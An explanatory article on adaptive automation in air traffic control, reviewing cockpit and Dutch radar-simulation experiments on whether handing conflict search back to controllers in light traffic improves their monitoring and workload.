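# Adaptive automation that returns tasks to air traffic controllers when traffic is light

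## What does a controller do when traffic is light, and what is adaptive automation?

In adaptive automation, the system changes its level of automation, or its share of the tasks, during operation. The idea began in the 1970s with research on aircraft cockpits. Researchers later applied it to air traffic control, where workload can rise and fall several times in one shift. In most proposals, the system helps the controller when traffic is heavy. In some, it also returns tasks when traffic is light, on the theory that people notice problems sooner when they do part of the work themselves.

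### Sectors, separation and conflicts

A controller looks after a sector, which is a block of airspace with defined boundaries. In the American centres that handle flights between airports, two people may share a sector. The radar controller talks to pilots and keeps aircraft apart, while the radar associate takes on supporting tasks, according to *Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce* (Hall, Grigg and colleagues, 2025). All three centres that the team visited (Seattle, Oakland and Miami) also combine sectors and split them again, so they can already match staffing to traffic by giving a single controller more airspace in a quiet hour. Adaptive automation moves work between a person and a machine instead of between people.

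Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, known as separation. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the US aviation regulator's rules for controllers, requires 5 nautical miles between aircraft en route and 3 nautical miles near airports, with many exceptions. The British regulator's rule, the CAA's *SERA.8005 Operation of air traffic control service*, sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to a height of roughly 41,000 feet, and at 2,000 feet above that. SKYbrary's *Loss of Separation*, an entry in an online safety reference, explains that two aircraft lose separation only if they breach both the horizontal and vertical minimums at once, so one jet may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them.

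A conflict is a predicted loss of that minimum distance. It is usually some minutes ahead, and the controller wants to find it while a small turn or a change of height will still resolve it.

A controller works in a loop. The controller watches the radar display and listens to the radio, predicts where each aircraft is going, decides whether anything needs to change, and instructs the pilot, then checks that the aircraft has done what the pilot agreed to. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American study of the human side of air traffic control, divides this loop into five mental stages, but notes that controllers do not always follow them in order. An experienced controller who recognises a familiar pattern may go straight to the instruction. Controllers also choose where to look next based on their understanding of the traffic, so they may fail to check something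 that their understanding leaves out.

### When little happens

The controller Adrian Bednarek describes the job with a saying among colleagues, "90 percent daily routine and 10 percent of rapid heartbeat", though popular accounts make it sound like constant strain. Vink, Peukert and Ott (2024), in *Minds on Autopilot*, surveyed more than 300 aviation staff, about 70% of them controllers, and found boredom more common among controllers than among pilots. The survey is weak evidence of how widespread boredom is, because people chose whether to answer, but it is better evidence that employers neglect the problem, since almost no one reported any training for it.

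The problem is more precisely underload than boredom. Underload means having so little to do that attention and performance suffer. In *Human Performance in the Spotlight* (2021), Young reserves the word for tasks whose demands are very low but not absent, such as supervising an automated system, and defines boredom as a lack of anything interesting or meaningful to do. Both differ from vigilance, which is the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period. In a sector, the rare event might be a pilot who reads back an instruction wrongly or an aircraft that drifts off its assigned height.

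Vigilance tends to fade, and in laboratory tasks most of the decline comes within about half an hour. In *Boredom and monotony as a consequence of automation*, Thackray (1980) expected automation to make controllers' work more monotonous, and he later helped test how well people watch a radar screen. In one of those experiments, described by the National Research Council, university students watched 16 simulated aircraft for two hours, with nine events to detect in every half hour. They caught every simulated equipment failure, which appeared as a row of Xs in the aircraft's label. Pairs of aircraft at the same height were harder to spot because the students had to compare labels. They missed about 4% of these pairs in the first hour and 13% in the second, and the average time to spot one rose from about 19 seconds to 28.

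Those participants were students whose only task was to watch, and an event about every three minutes is not rare. For working controllers, the council found no evidence of a significant decline within two hours, the normal American limit for one session at the screen. It also found very few studies in real control rooms, so the question was still largely open.

Incident records point towards quiet periods, but they are hard to read. Canadian investigators looked at 217 incidents and found that most of the controllers' errors came when traffic was simple. The obvious trouble is that these are counts. If most working hours are quiet, most errors will fall in quiet hours even if each such hour is safer than a busy one. A related Canadian analysis linked errors in light traffic with the late night and early morning, when people are sleepy anyway. Another, of 265 irregularities, found about 40%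 in the controller's first 30 minutes at the position, which is not what one would expect if long watching were the main cause. (Short stints would produce some of that pattern by themselves.)

The period just after a traffic peak may deserve separate attention. HindSight (2007), a safety magazine for controllers, reported on incidents in which traffic had dropped and a tired or preoccupied controller lost focus on less prominent aircraft. The second controller, who had helped watch the traffic during the peak, was probably recovering too.

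In such moments the controller loses situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. A controller may see both aircraft and know both heights, and still fail to anticipate that one will climb through the other's path.

Automation can also put a supervisor out of the loop, which means that he or she has lost track of the automated process and is slow to detect or correct its failures. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. Poor situation awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure, and the most likely cause was that people had shifted from working through the problem to passively receiving answers. Young estimates that attention takes tens of seconds, perhaps a minute, to recover after underload. Two airliners flying toward each other at ordinary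 cruising speeds get about 15 nautical miles closer in a minute.

### Traffic, workload and alertness

It is tempting to treat light traffic, low workload and low alertness as one thing. Two imagined cases pull them apart.

When traffic is light, a controller might be handling four aircraft by hand. One is climbing through another's altitude, the pilot of the third wants a route around a storm, and the pilot of the fourth has misheard an instruction. The workload is moderate and may be high for a minute or two. The controller is probably alert, because every aircraft needs attention.

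In the other case, traffic is very heavy, but a machine handles the fifty aircraft while the controller watches. The controller has not spoken for twenty minutes. Workload here depends on whether the controller is checking the machine's choices one by one, which is hard work, or has stopped checking, which leaves almost none. Alertness may sink in either case, and a count of aircraft would not show the controller's workload or alertness.

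Traffic volume is the number of aircraft in the airspace. Workload depends on both what the task demands and what the person can bring to it, though the National Research Council concedes that there is no agreed definition. Alertness is the person's readiness to notice and respond. The council's review also suggests that workload can be high even when there is little to do. Joel Warm and colleagues found that simple watching tasks can load people about as heavily as problem solving. On a simulated air traffic display, advance notice of a conflict made the task feel easier, although it left people with less to do. If Warm and colleagues are right, a bored controller may be working quite hard, and "underload" is a poor name for at least some of what goes wrong on a quiet shift. Young acknowledges this dispute without settling it.

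### What a machine can take over

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defines automation as a device or system that does, partly or fully, something a human operator used to do. "Partly" covers a great deal. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sorted the possibilities into four stages, which correspond roughly to the controller's own loop:

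- **Acquiring information.** The machine gathers data and may filter them, for instance by highlighting the aircraft about to enter the sector.
- **Analysing it.** From positions, headings and speeds the machine works out how close two aircraft will come, and flags a conflict.
- **Deciding.** The machine proposes or selects a solution, such as a turn for one of the two.
- **Acting.** The machine carries the choice out, for example by sending the instruction to the cockpit over a data link.

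Each stage can have more or less automation. A widely used scale for decisions has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 4 it suggests one option, at level 6 it acts unless the human objects in time, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human. A single system can be highly automated at some stages and not at others. An airliner's collision-avoidance system detects the other aircraft, predicts the danger and selects a manoeuvre, but Inagaki (2003) points out in *Adaptive Automation* that it cannot fly the manoeuvre. It calls out an instruction such as "climb", which the pilots carry out.

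With static automation, designers fix the system's share of the tasks in advance, and it stays the same. With adaptive automation, the system changes its share or the level of automation during operation, while with adaptable automation the human makes those changes. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025) also distinguish the two by who initiates the change when they compare factory robots.

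Adaptive automation needs a rule about workload, performance or safety that determines when control moves between human and machine during operation. The trigger is the measured condition that makes the system change who does what. It may be a traffic count, a lapse in performance or a signal from the controller's body. Inagaki imagines a change that is not adaptive. Pilots have prepared an automatic landing when the wind shifts and the controller sends them to a runway without the equipment for one, so they switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. Control moves from machine to human, but not because of a rule about workload, performance or safety.

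Two narrower terms describe what the system does once the trigger fires. Adaptive aiding gives a person machine help when it is needed and withdraws it otherwise. Adaptive task allocation moves a whole task between machine and person, including back to the person for a time. Inagaki, like many writers, treats adaptive aiding and adaptive automation as synonyms, but the narrower usage is worth keeping because it distinguishes withdrawing help the controller can manage without from returning a task the controller ought to practise.

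### One afternoon shift

Suppose a controller sits down at one o'clock with seven aircraft in her sector. The machine displays the radar picture and the aircraft labels. She does everything else: accepting aircraft from neighbouring sectors, searching for conflicts, deciding how to resolve them and speaking to the pilots.

At two o'clock the count passes fifteen, the trigger in this imagined system, and the machine takes over two tasks. It accepts incoming aircraft, and it searches for conflicts and lists the pairs it finds. The controller still chooses every solution and gives every instruction. In terms of the four stages, the machine has taken over the analysis of conflicts and one routine kind of action, but not the decisions about how to resolve conflicts.

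By three the rush is over and the controller has fewer than ten aircraft. The automation returns two tasks to her: accepting aircraft and searching for conflicts. A message on the display announces the change, and the list of conflicts disappears. A separate alarm, which sounds when two aircraft are about to lose separation, stays on, as it has all afternoon.

At three, her share of the work rises as traffic falls. Whether her workload also rises depends on how much work the lighter traffic has removed. Her alertness is hard to predict, since she may be relieved, tired or both. Her return-to-manual performance is how quickly and accurately she finds conflicts in the minutes after the list disappears, and a poor result would count against the arrangement. Static automation might have kept the search task all afternoon, while adaptable automation would have handed it back only when she pressed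 a key.

### Measuring the controller

A controller's performance alone doesn't reveal her workload. Jean-Claude Sperandio showed in 1971 that controllers handle more traffic by spending less time on each aircraft, so their performance can hold steady while their spare capacity shrinks. Counts of keystrokes and radio calls don't capture the thinking involved. Experimenters therefore add other measures, though each of these misses something too.

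| Measure | What it records | Usual reading of a rise or fall | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | The person's own ratings of mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration, usually after a task | Higher means the task felt more loading; lower means it felt easier | It relies on memory and misses changes from minute to minute |
| Heart rate variability | Variation in the time between heartbeats | A fall suggests more mental effort; a rise suggests less | Speech, breathing and movement also change it |
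| Pupil diameter | The width of the pupil | Wider suggests more effort; narrower suggests less effort, or drowsiness | Brightness can have a larger effect than effort |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp, sorted by frequency | More fast (beta) activity relative to slower (alpha and theta) suggests engagement; less suggests disengagement | Some slow activity also rises with effort |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point, for how long and how often | More frequent checks of each aircraft suggest active monitoring; fewer suggest neglect | A person can look at something without taking it in |
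| Questions about the traffic picture | Answers about positions, heights and coming conflicts, often with the simulation paused and the screen blank | More correct answers mean better situation awareness; fewer mean worse | The pause interrupts the task, and the questions partly test memory |

Designers are interested in EEG because it could in principle trigger adaptive automation from moment to moment. In *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) were hopeful about newer sensors but listed the older difficulties: the signals are hard to read in noisy surroundings, and the method for interpreting them must be constantly retuned for each person.

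Bodily measures are most ambiguous when traffic is light. A narrower pupil and a more variable heartbeat at three o'clock could mean that the controller is handling seven aircraft comfortably or that she is drifting off. To tell which, an experimenter has to track where she is looking, or stop the simulation and ask her what is about to happen.

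## Why should doing a task by hand for a while make someone a better monitor?

The argument for returning conflict search to controllers when traffic is light began with research on aircraft cockpits that initially had nothing to do with vigilance. In the mid-1970s, William Rouse, a researcher at the University of Illinois, was working out for NASA how a pilot and a computer should divide decisions between them. *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976) described the cockpit as a queue in which tasks arrive at random and the pilot and the computer both handle them. Both make mistakes, and communication between them is imperfect. The team thought of the computer as "a copilot of sorts" and wanted a rule for switching it on and off.

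Queueing theory already had rules for when to start and stop a server. One model that the team reviewed penalizes both switching a server on or off and keeping customers waiting. The best policy is to start the server when the queue grows past one threshold and stop it when the queue shrinks to a lower one. In a cockpit, the computer would start work when tasks pile up and stop when they have been cleared. It would stop only to save resources, because the model includes no benefit to the pilot from having the work back.

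By 1988 Rouse was calling the idea adaptive aiding. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, quote his recollection that pilots who heard of it in 1974 and 1975 responded with anything from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". Their report, written for the US Navy, collected hopes that adaptive automation might regulate workload, sustain vigilance, preserve skills and keep the pilot involved. The last three require the pilot to do some of the work. They suggested that designers should aim for the best workload instead of the lowest.

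Later writers treat relieving operators of tasks and returning tasks to them as two parts of keeping workload balanced. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) traces adaptive allocation to homeostasis, the body's way of holding conditions such as temperature steady. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes a band of "proper" workload, with the automation doing less when workload is low. But relief and return need different evidence. Relief works if the pilot copes better while the automation is helping, whereas return works if the pilot monitors better after the automation takes the task back, or at least remains able to do the task. The navy programme was also an unlikely place to look for remedies for boredom, because it was concerned with fighter cockpits, where the 1992 report says low workload might be less of a problem than in airliners.

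### The argument for giving work back

Four premises support the return of a task:

1. People detect fewer faults when they only watch a process than when they also operate it.
2. Operating the process refreshes their picture of it.
3. Some of the advantage lasts after the machine resumes the task.
4. The manual spell costs less than the better monitoring gains.

When Parasuraman and colleagues drafted their review in 1990, they could find only a handful of experiments comparing watching a task with doing it. Wickens and Kessel (1981) asked people to notice a sudden change in how a tracking system responded. People who only watched the system noticed the change more slowly than those who also steered it, probably because those steering could feel the change through the control stick as well as see it. Controllers don't get this benefit, because they can't feel an aircraft drift off its altitude.

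Idaszak (1989) found a similar advantage for people who ran a simulated industrial process over people who only monitored it. But the passive group also had to watch a film of nature scenes and answer questions about it, so distraction could explain the result. Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987) found the opposite in a task where participants assigned customers to queues and looked for wrong assignments. They caught more errors when they believed a computer was doing the assigning. However, the "computer" was a replay of each person's earlier session, so people may have noticed errors they had missed the first time. Kibbe and Wilson (1989) ran three experiments with a simulated electronic-warfare display and found no difference between manual and automatic operation in how much people remembered of the display.

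This support was weak. The 1992 review suggested that watching might be a disadvantage only in continuous tracking tasks, and it acknowledged that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the benefits of adaptive automation in a laboratory, simulator or cockpit.

Better evidence for the first premise soon came from the same programme. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a navy progress report edited by Morrison (1993), describes an experiment in which people without pilot training looked for engine malfunctions while doing two other tasks. They detected over 75% of malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand, but about 32% when a machine did it and they had to catch what it missed. The drop was apparent after about 20 minutes. Eight experienced pilots showed a smaller drop, from about 70% to about 55%.

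The participants steered and managed fuel by hand throughout, and their detection suffered most when they had this other work to do. The experiment therefore shows poor monitoring by busy people, not underloaded ones. The engine task consists of watching gauges and responding when one goes wrong, so a person doing it "by hand" is still monitoring, but without automation watching too. This makes the task more like conflict search than its cockpit setting suggests.

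### The engine-monitoring experiment

When later writers discuss returning tasks to operators, most cite the experiment in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Participants did three tasks at once on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simplified flight simulation that NASA had developed for personal computers. In the tracking task, they used a control stick to keep a drifting marker on its target. In the fuel task, they turned pumps on and off to keep the tanks at the right levels. In the engine-monitoring task, the machine checked for malfunctions imperfectly, and participants had to report any it missed.

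The experiment lasted 90 minutes, in three sessions of 30. The experimenters divided each session into blocks of ten minutes and changed only who did the engine task:

| Group | First 40 minutes | Next 10 minutes | Last 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive control | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Model-based | Machine | Participant | Machine |
| Performance-based | Machine | Participant, if earlier detection fell below a set criterion; otherwise machine | Machine |

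The model-based group got the task back at a set time, because the researchers expected anyone's monitoring to have slipped by then. In the performance-based group, the handover depended on each person's record. All groups detected few of the machine's failures in the first 40 minutes. After ten minutes of doing the task by hand, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than the control group, although the machine was again doing the task.

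Morrison's report gives an earlier account of the same design, with eighteen participants who had no pilot training, about six per group. Detection averaged about 35% before the period of manual control. Afterwards it averaged about 62% in the adaptive groups, with little difference between the two ways of deciding on the handover. Pilots who followed the model-based schedule also improved, from a higher starting point.

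With groups this small, simpler explanations are worth considering. Selection may explain the improvement in the performance-based group, because people chosen after a bad run tend to do better next time regardless of what is done to them. But it cannot explain why the model-based group improved by about as much, since everyone in that group got the task back regardless of their score.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. The researchers followed it for 40 minutes, and it faded over that time. According to a second chapter in the report, detection in the first block after the manual spell was 60%, against roughly 30% in the control group, and the gap then narrowed. According to a third chapter, detection returned to its level at the start of the experiment and then declined at about the same rate as before. If so, detection should have averaged near 35% over the last 40 minutes,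 much as it did over the first 40. The 62% figure therefore probably describes the period soon after the manual spell better than the whole 40 minutes.

The researchers also ran a two-hour version in which participants did the engine task by hand twice, in the fifth and eighth blocks. Participants monitored better after these spells than before the first. The researchers suggested that repeated spells might prevent the decline indefinitely, and that designers could set the interval between them according to the level of detection they required. Two spells in two hours are weak evidence for an indefinite effect, since nobody knows whether a tenth spell would work as well as the second.

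### Shorter cycles, other moments and a null result

At the start of the programme, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1991) examined quicker alternation between manual and automatic control, in ten-minute blocks. In one such experiment, which Morrison's report summarises, 24 people did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then had one task automated for ten, then did all three by hand again, and repeated the sequence four times. They performed better on the remaining tasks while one was automated, though the advantage shrank with practice. The researchers found no loss when the automated task returned to manual control. These results support using automation to relieve workload and suggest that ten minutes away from a task does little harm, but they don't show that manual work improves monitoring.

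Much faster switching has drawbacks. In another of the programme's experiments, participants switched the tracking task between manual and automatic control three to ten times in 20 minutes, and performance was worse when there were more switches. Nine graduate students later worked on schedules that switched every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They tracked most accurately on the 15-second schedule but also made the largest errors just after regaining control, and they rated the workload lowest on the 60-second schedule. They seem to have tracked more accurately by working harder. Seconds of manual control keep people busy, while ten minutes may be enough to settle into the task, but no one has systematically tested the durations in between.

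The timing of the handover seems to matter too. Some of the same researchers later ran a one-hour experiment with 24 pilots that combined help with one task and the return of another. Tracking was hard for the first and last 20 minutes and easy for the 20 in between, roughly imitating take-off, cruise and landing. One group got help with tracking in the hard phases and took over the engine task for ten minutes in the easy phase. A second group got the same measures at the wrong times, with help when tracking was easy and the engine task when tracking was hard. A third group got neither.

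The well-timed group did better than the others on all three tasks and reported lower workload. It also kept detecting more of the machine's failures in the last 20 minutes, when the machine was doing the engine task again. This may be an after-effect of the manual spell, which would confirm the 1996 result. But the group was also getting help with tracking then, which left more attention for the engine gauges, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

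The badly timed group also did the engine task by hand early on. If manual work by itself improves later monitoring, these pilots should have monitored better in the middle phase, but overall they did no better than the pilots who got no adaptation. With eight pilots to a group, a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that a manual spell helps only if the person has attention to spare for it, which favours returning tasks to controllers when traffic is light rather than heavy.

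At least one attempt to reproduce the benefit failed. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, tested 60 people on the original task battery and its successor, using both cathode-ray and flat screens. Four groups got the monitoring task back halfway through, and a control group did not. Getting the task back made no significant difference. Mustapha Mouloua, who co-authored the 1996 experiment, was on the team, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the result. If the five groups were equal, each had about twelve members, roughly double the number in the 1993 account. A non-significant result in groups that size does not rule out a real effect, but an effect that nearly doubles detection should have been visible.

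In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 experiments published since 2000 and found that adaptive automation produced a modest average gain in safety and the handling of failures, about 0.30 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.55. This average mixes systems that add help under pressure with systems that return work, so it doesn't establish whether returning work improves monitoring. Only two of the experiments tested lasting skill by having people do manual work afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and static support, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive support.

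### What the ten minutes might change

The usual explanation for the 1996 effect, if it is real, is that working on the process reminds people how it behaves and updates their picture of its current state. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) similarly concludes from the experiment that people cannot simply "forget" a task once a machine performs it completely.

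If doing a task by hand helps by renewing people's knowledge, it should help most when the meaning of what they see depends on what went before. In fuel management, for example, whether a running pump is good or bad depends on the state of the tanks and the other pumps. An engine gauge needs no such context, since a reading in the danger zone means the same at minute 80 as at minute 5. Consistent with this explanation, Morrison's report mentions that the improvement seemed greater for tasks that depend on context. But the best-documented gain is in engine monitoring, where there was little to forget, so renewed knowledge is unlikely to be the only reason manual work helps.

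A second possible explanation is that doing the task by hand lowers people's trust in the automation. Someone who has just found malfunctions unaided may realise how many the machine misses, and then check it more often. Reliability clearly affects where people look. In a more recent experiment, 80 students spent longer looking at an automated task when the automation never worked than when it always worked.

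However, trust does not depend only on the machine's success rate. In one of the navy programme's experiments, the automation's reliability was constantly high, constantly low or variable, and people monitored worse with either constant level than with variable reliability. A poor record alone was therefore not enough to keep them watching. Perhaps people relax when a machine becomes predictable, even predictably bad, and handing a task back to them interrupts this. That would explain why the benefit wears off as the routine returns.

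Doing a task by hand may also help because the warning and the change of job make a person who has settled into a routine more alert. The control group in the 1996 experiment had no such interruption, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of doing the engine task from the effect of doing anything different for ten minutes. A third group that took a break or switched to an unrelated task before the automation resumed would have helped. Pilots whose task changes were badly timed had plenty of warnings and changes but did not measurably improve, which is some evidence against the idea that any interruption is enough.

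The best way to improve monitoring depends on which explanation is right. If doing the task by hand helps by raising arousal, a short break or a conversation might work as well, with less risk. If it helps by lowering trust in the machine, that would be a reason to show people its mistakes. People need to do the very task they will later supervise only if the benefit comes from renewed knowledge, the explanation with the weakest support from the engine experiments.

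### What the spell costs

The fourth premise has had the least attention, although the published figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose 100 malfunctions occur at a steady rate over 50 minutes. With no manual spell, the machine catches its usual share and the person catches 35% of the rest. With a spell, the person works alone for the first ten minutes and catches 75%; then the machine resumes, and the person catches 62% of what it misses. (This is generous to the spell, since the 62% probably faded.)

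| Share of malfunctions the machine catches | Total caught without a spell | Total caught with a spell |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80.5 | 85.9 |
| 90% | 93.5 | 92.0 |
| 99% | 99.4 | 94.7 |

A spell of manual work reduces the total number of missed malfunctions only if the machine catches less than about 86% of them. Above that, the malfunctions a person misses while working alone outnumber the extra ones they catch later. The manual spell also takes attention from other work. In the short-cycle experiment, automating the monitoring task improved performance on the other two tasks by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a person who takes the task back presumably loses that gain during the spell.

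The calculation rests on the large assumption that all misses are equally bad. The faults that a very reliable machine misses may be the strange and dangerous ones, and then catching a few more of them could justify many small lapses. Designers can also leave the machine running in the background while the person works by hand, with an alarm for anything the person overlooks. This removes most of the direct harm from lapses, but it may also remove some of the benefit if the person knows the alarm is there as a backup.

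### From engine gauges to a radar screen

Hilburn noted in *Dynamic decision aiding* that the early evidence for adaptive automation came mostly from control and monitoring tasks, and he and his colleagues tried to narrow that gap by studying controllers in Dutch simulations. The cockpit experiments mainly used novices without flight training, along with some small groups of pilots, and none of them were doing a controller's job. They had practised briefly on a simplified simulation, whereas a controller has years of habits about where to look and when to worry. Such habits might make her less prone to lapses, as they seem to have done for the pilots, so a period of manual work might improve her monitoring less.

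Searching for conflicts also depends more on history than reading gauges does. To judge whether two aircraft will come too close, a controller needs to know what she has told each pilot and what each aircraft is about to do. Refreshing that knowledge by working manually could therefore matter more at a radar screen than in the engine task. The knowledge would also go out of date faster, because the aircraft she has just handled soon leave the sector and others replace them. A benefit that lasts 40 minutes would have to come from something more general, such as a habit of checking.

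The simulations differ most from a real sector when workload is low. In the simulations, malfunctions were frequent enough for the experimenters to calculate a detection rate for every ten minutes. To lower workload, they made the tracking task easier but still had participants watch an engine panel for faults. In a sector, the drop in traffic that frees the controller to take back conflict search also removes most of the conflicts, so she might search by hand for ten minutes with none to find. None of the cockpit experiments tested whether a manual period with nothing to find makes someone a better monitor.

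## What did Hilburn, Parasuraman and colleagues find in air traffic simulations?

In the mid-1990s Brian Hilburn, his colleague Jorna and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman began testing automated help at the radar screen, using simulations of Dutch airspace at NLR, the national aerospace laboratory in Amsterdam. The laboratory was mainly worried about growing traffic rather than boredom. Hilburn wrote in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), the proceedings of a 1998 conference, that Europe expected nearly 50% more civil air traffic within seven years and that its busiest airports were already full. Controllers would need new tools, and NLR wanted to know how the tools would affect them.

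In the fixed-level simulations, the team compared different amounts of help, each in light and in heavy traffic. In the adaptive study, they compared help that came on only when traffic was heavy with permanent help and with no help. Only the adaptive study tested adaptive automation, but most of what the team learned about monitoring comes from the fixed-level simulations.

### Help with arriving aircraft

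Arriving airliners have to descend, slow down and merge into a line for the runway. The controller decides when each one starts down and how fast it flies, and a poor early choice means extra turns and speed changes later. The Descent Advisor, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center, calculates a descent for each aircraft and suggests instructions that should bring it to a given point at the right time, or at the right distance behind the aircraft ahead. It is one of three tools for scheduling and sequencing arrivals in the Center-TRACON Automation System. By 1998 several American control centres were testing it. The NLR team used the Descent Advisor in the adaptive study.

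The fixed-level simulations had three levels of help. At the lowest, controllers had only the traffic display and had to find and solve conflicts themselves. At the middle level, software also detected conflicts, and at the highest, it proposed solutions too. The simulations paired each level with two amounts of traffic, for six combinations.

Jorna described two opposite expectations about the result. If software takes over the search for conflicts, the controller has less to do. But the controller is still responsible for the outcome and so has to check the software's advice, which may take as much thought as working out a solution from scratch. Controllers can avoid this work by accepting the advice unchecked, but then they are no longer actively involved in the decisions. A fall in workload could therefore be good or bad, depending on whether the controllers were still paying attention.

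### Results with fixed levels of help

The measures disagreed:

| Measure | Change when controllers had automated help | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate variability | Rose | Less mental effort |
| Pupil diameter | Fell | Less mental effort |
| Time to notice that an aircraft had not acknowledged an instruction | Fell | Better monitoring |
| Controllers' own workload ratings | Rose | More workload |

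The laboratory measured heart rate variability using a slow rhythm in the heartbeat that repeats about every ten seconds. This rhythm comes from the body's short-term control of blood pressure and tends to weaken when people concentrate. Hilburn considered air traffic simulations a good setting for bodily measures, including pupil diameter, because experimenters can keep the lighting steady without making the work unrealistic.

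Jorna plotted the averages but gave neither the number of controllers nor a significance test, so the size and reliability of the relief are hard to judge. Another NLR experiment gives some idea of how sensitive the instruments were. It compared three displays for data link, a digital message service that replaces the radio for routine instructions. Heavier traffic reduced heart rate variability, F(1,9) = 57.4, and widened the pupils, F(1,7) = 51.8 (both p < 0.001). F compares the effect of traffic with how much that effect varied between controllers. The second number in each bracket implies ten controllers for the heart measure and eight for the pupil measure. After setting aside stable differences between people, traffic accounted for roughly 86% of the variation in the heart measure and 88% in the pupil measure.

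Hilburn reports that heart rate variability fell as traffic rose, and mistakenly adds in brackets that this indicates a decrease in workload. By the definition he gives one sentence earlier, it indicates an increase, and he treats it as an increase in the discussion of pupils that follows.

The physiological measures distinguished less clearly between the displays. The baseline display made controllers enter each part of an instruction separately and listed the pilots' replies in a table. The best one let them combine the parts and showed replies as symbols. Heart rate variability indicated significantly lower workload with the best display than with the baseline (p < 0.01), but pupil diameter showed only a trend in the same direction. If the fixed-level simulations used similar numbers of people, they could easily have detected the difference between light and heavy traffic but left much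 more doubt about the difference between two levels of help.

In the display experiment, Hilburn attributed most of the improvement to the combined entry of instructions, which takes no decision away from the controller. A better way of entering instructions may therefore provide some of the relief that designers hope to get from automation, without taking over a task that must later be handed back.

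### Noticing a missing reply

On the radio, a pilot repeats an instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. Over data link, the controller selects an aircraft's label on the screen, chooses a new height, speed or heading and sends it, and the pilot confirms it with a message. If no confirmation comes, the controller can't assume that the aircraft will follow the plan. If it stays at its old height, it could conflict with another aircraft that the controller has just cleared to climb.

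In the fixed-level simulations, an aircraft occasionally failed to acknowledge an instruction, and the experimenters timed how long the controller took to notice. They used this as a second task to gauge spare attention, because someone whose main work takes nearly all their attention will be slower to notice a missing message. Jorna also treated the response time as an indication of situation awareness, which he defined narrowly here as awareness of communications and aircraft status.

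Controllers noticed missing replies sooner when they had automated help. This is compatible with the 1996 engine-monitoring experiment because the two experiments measured different kinds of monitoring. In the engine experiment, participants had to catch the automation's own failures, and they missed most of them until they had spent a while doing the engine task by hand. At NLR, the software helped with conflicts, and the controllers watched for missing replies, which they had to do themselves at every level of help.

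Both results could come from the same process. A busy person who trusts a machine with one task checks it less often and has more attention for everything else. The person does the remaining tasks better but gets worse at catching the machine's mistakes. To find out whether this happened at NLR, the experimenters would have had to make the conflict software fail, for example by leaving one dangerous pair of aircraft off its list. The time to notice a missing reply doesn't measure how soon a controller would have found that pair.

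The result weakens the broad claim that automation makes controllers inattentive, because inattentive controllers should have been slower to notice missing replies, and these controllers became quicker. Their quicker responses also make it harder to read the bodily measures as signs of drowsiness. The better explanation is that the software reduced their effort and left them more capacity for communications, though they may still have neglected the search for conflicts.

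### Help that came and went with the traffic

The adaptive study is the one that supporters of adaptive automation usually cite. Hilburn, Jorna, Byrne and Parasuraman described it in Mouloua and Koonce's *Human-automation interaction* (1997), the proceedings of a conference in Florida in March 1996, so the simulations probably took place at least a year before the publication date. The comparison had three schedules:

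| Schedule | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Always manual | No aid | No aid |
| Always automated | Aid | Aid |
| Adaptive | No aid | Aid |

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn summarise the result in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua. Bodily measures showed a significant workload benefit when controllers received the Descent Advisor adaptively in heavy traffic, compared with having it throughout. The chapter also mentions a benefit over having the aid "at low traffic loads", but doesn't explain whether this means the light-traffic part of a schedule or another condition in which help came only in light traffic.

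The advantage over permanent help is puzzling because, in heavy traffic, controllers on the adaptive schedule had the same aid as those on the always-automated schedule. If workload was lower on the adaptive schedule at that point, the cause must be either what happened earlier or the switch itself.

Hilburn reported that in heavy traffic, controllers' pupils were about as wide under permanent manual control as under permanent automation. He suggested a ceiling effect, in which the traffic was so demanding that pupils had widened about as far as they would and could no longer show a difference. That is possible, but if automation gives no measurable relief when it is always on, it should not give relief merely because it was off beforehand. The finding also does not fit well with the fixed-level simulations, where controllers' pupils were narrower when they had help.

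The adaptive advantage could have several explanations. Controllers who had just worked a quiet period by hand may have understood the traffic better when the busy period began, and so found the aid's advice easier to judge. That would be a benefit of returning work to them, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. Controllers may also have felt relieved when the aid came on, and a change in mood could affect their pupils and heartbeat. The group was small, so the advantage could also be due to chance. An experimenter could separate the first two explanations by giving every controller the same busy period with the aid, after either a manual or an automated quiet period, and by including a group whose aid went off and came back on just before the traffic rose.

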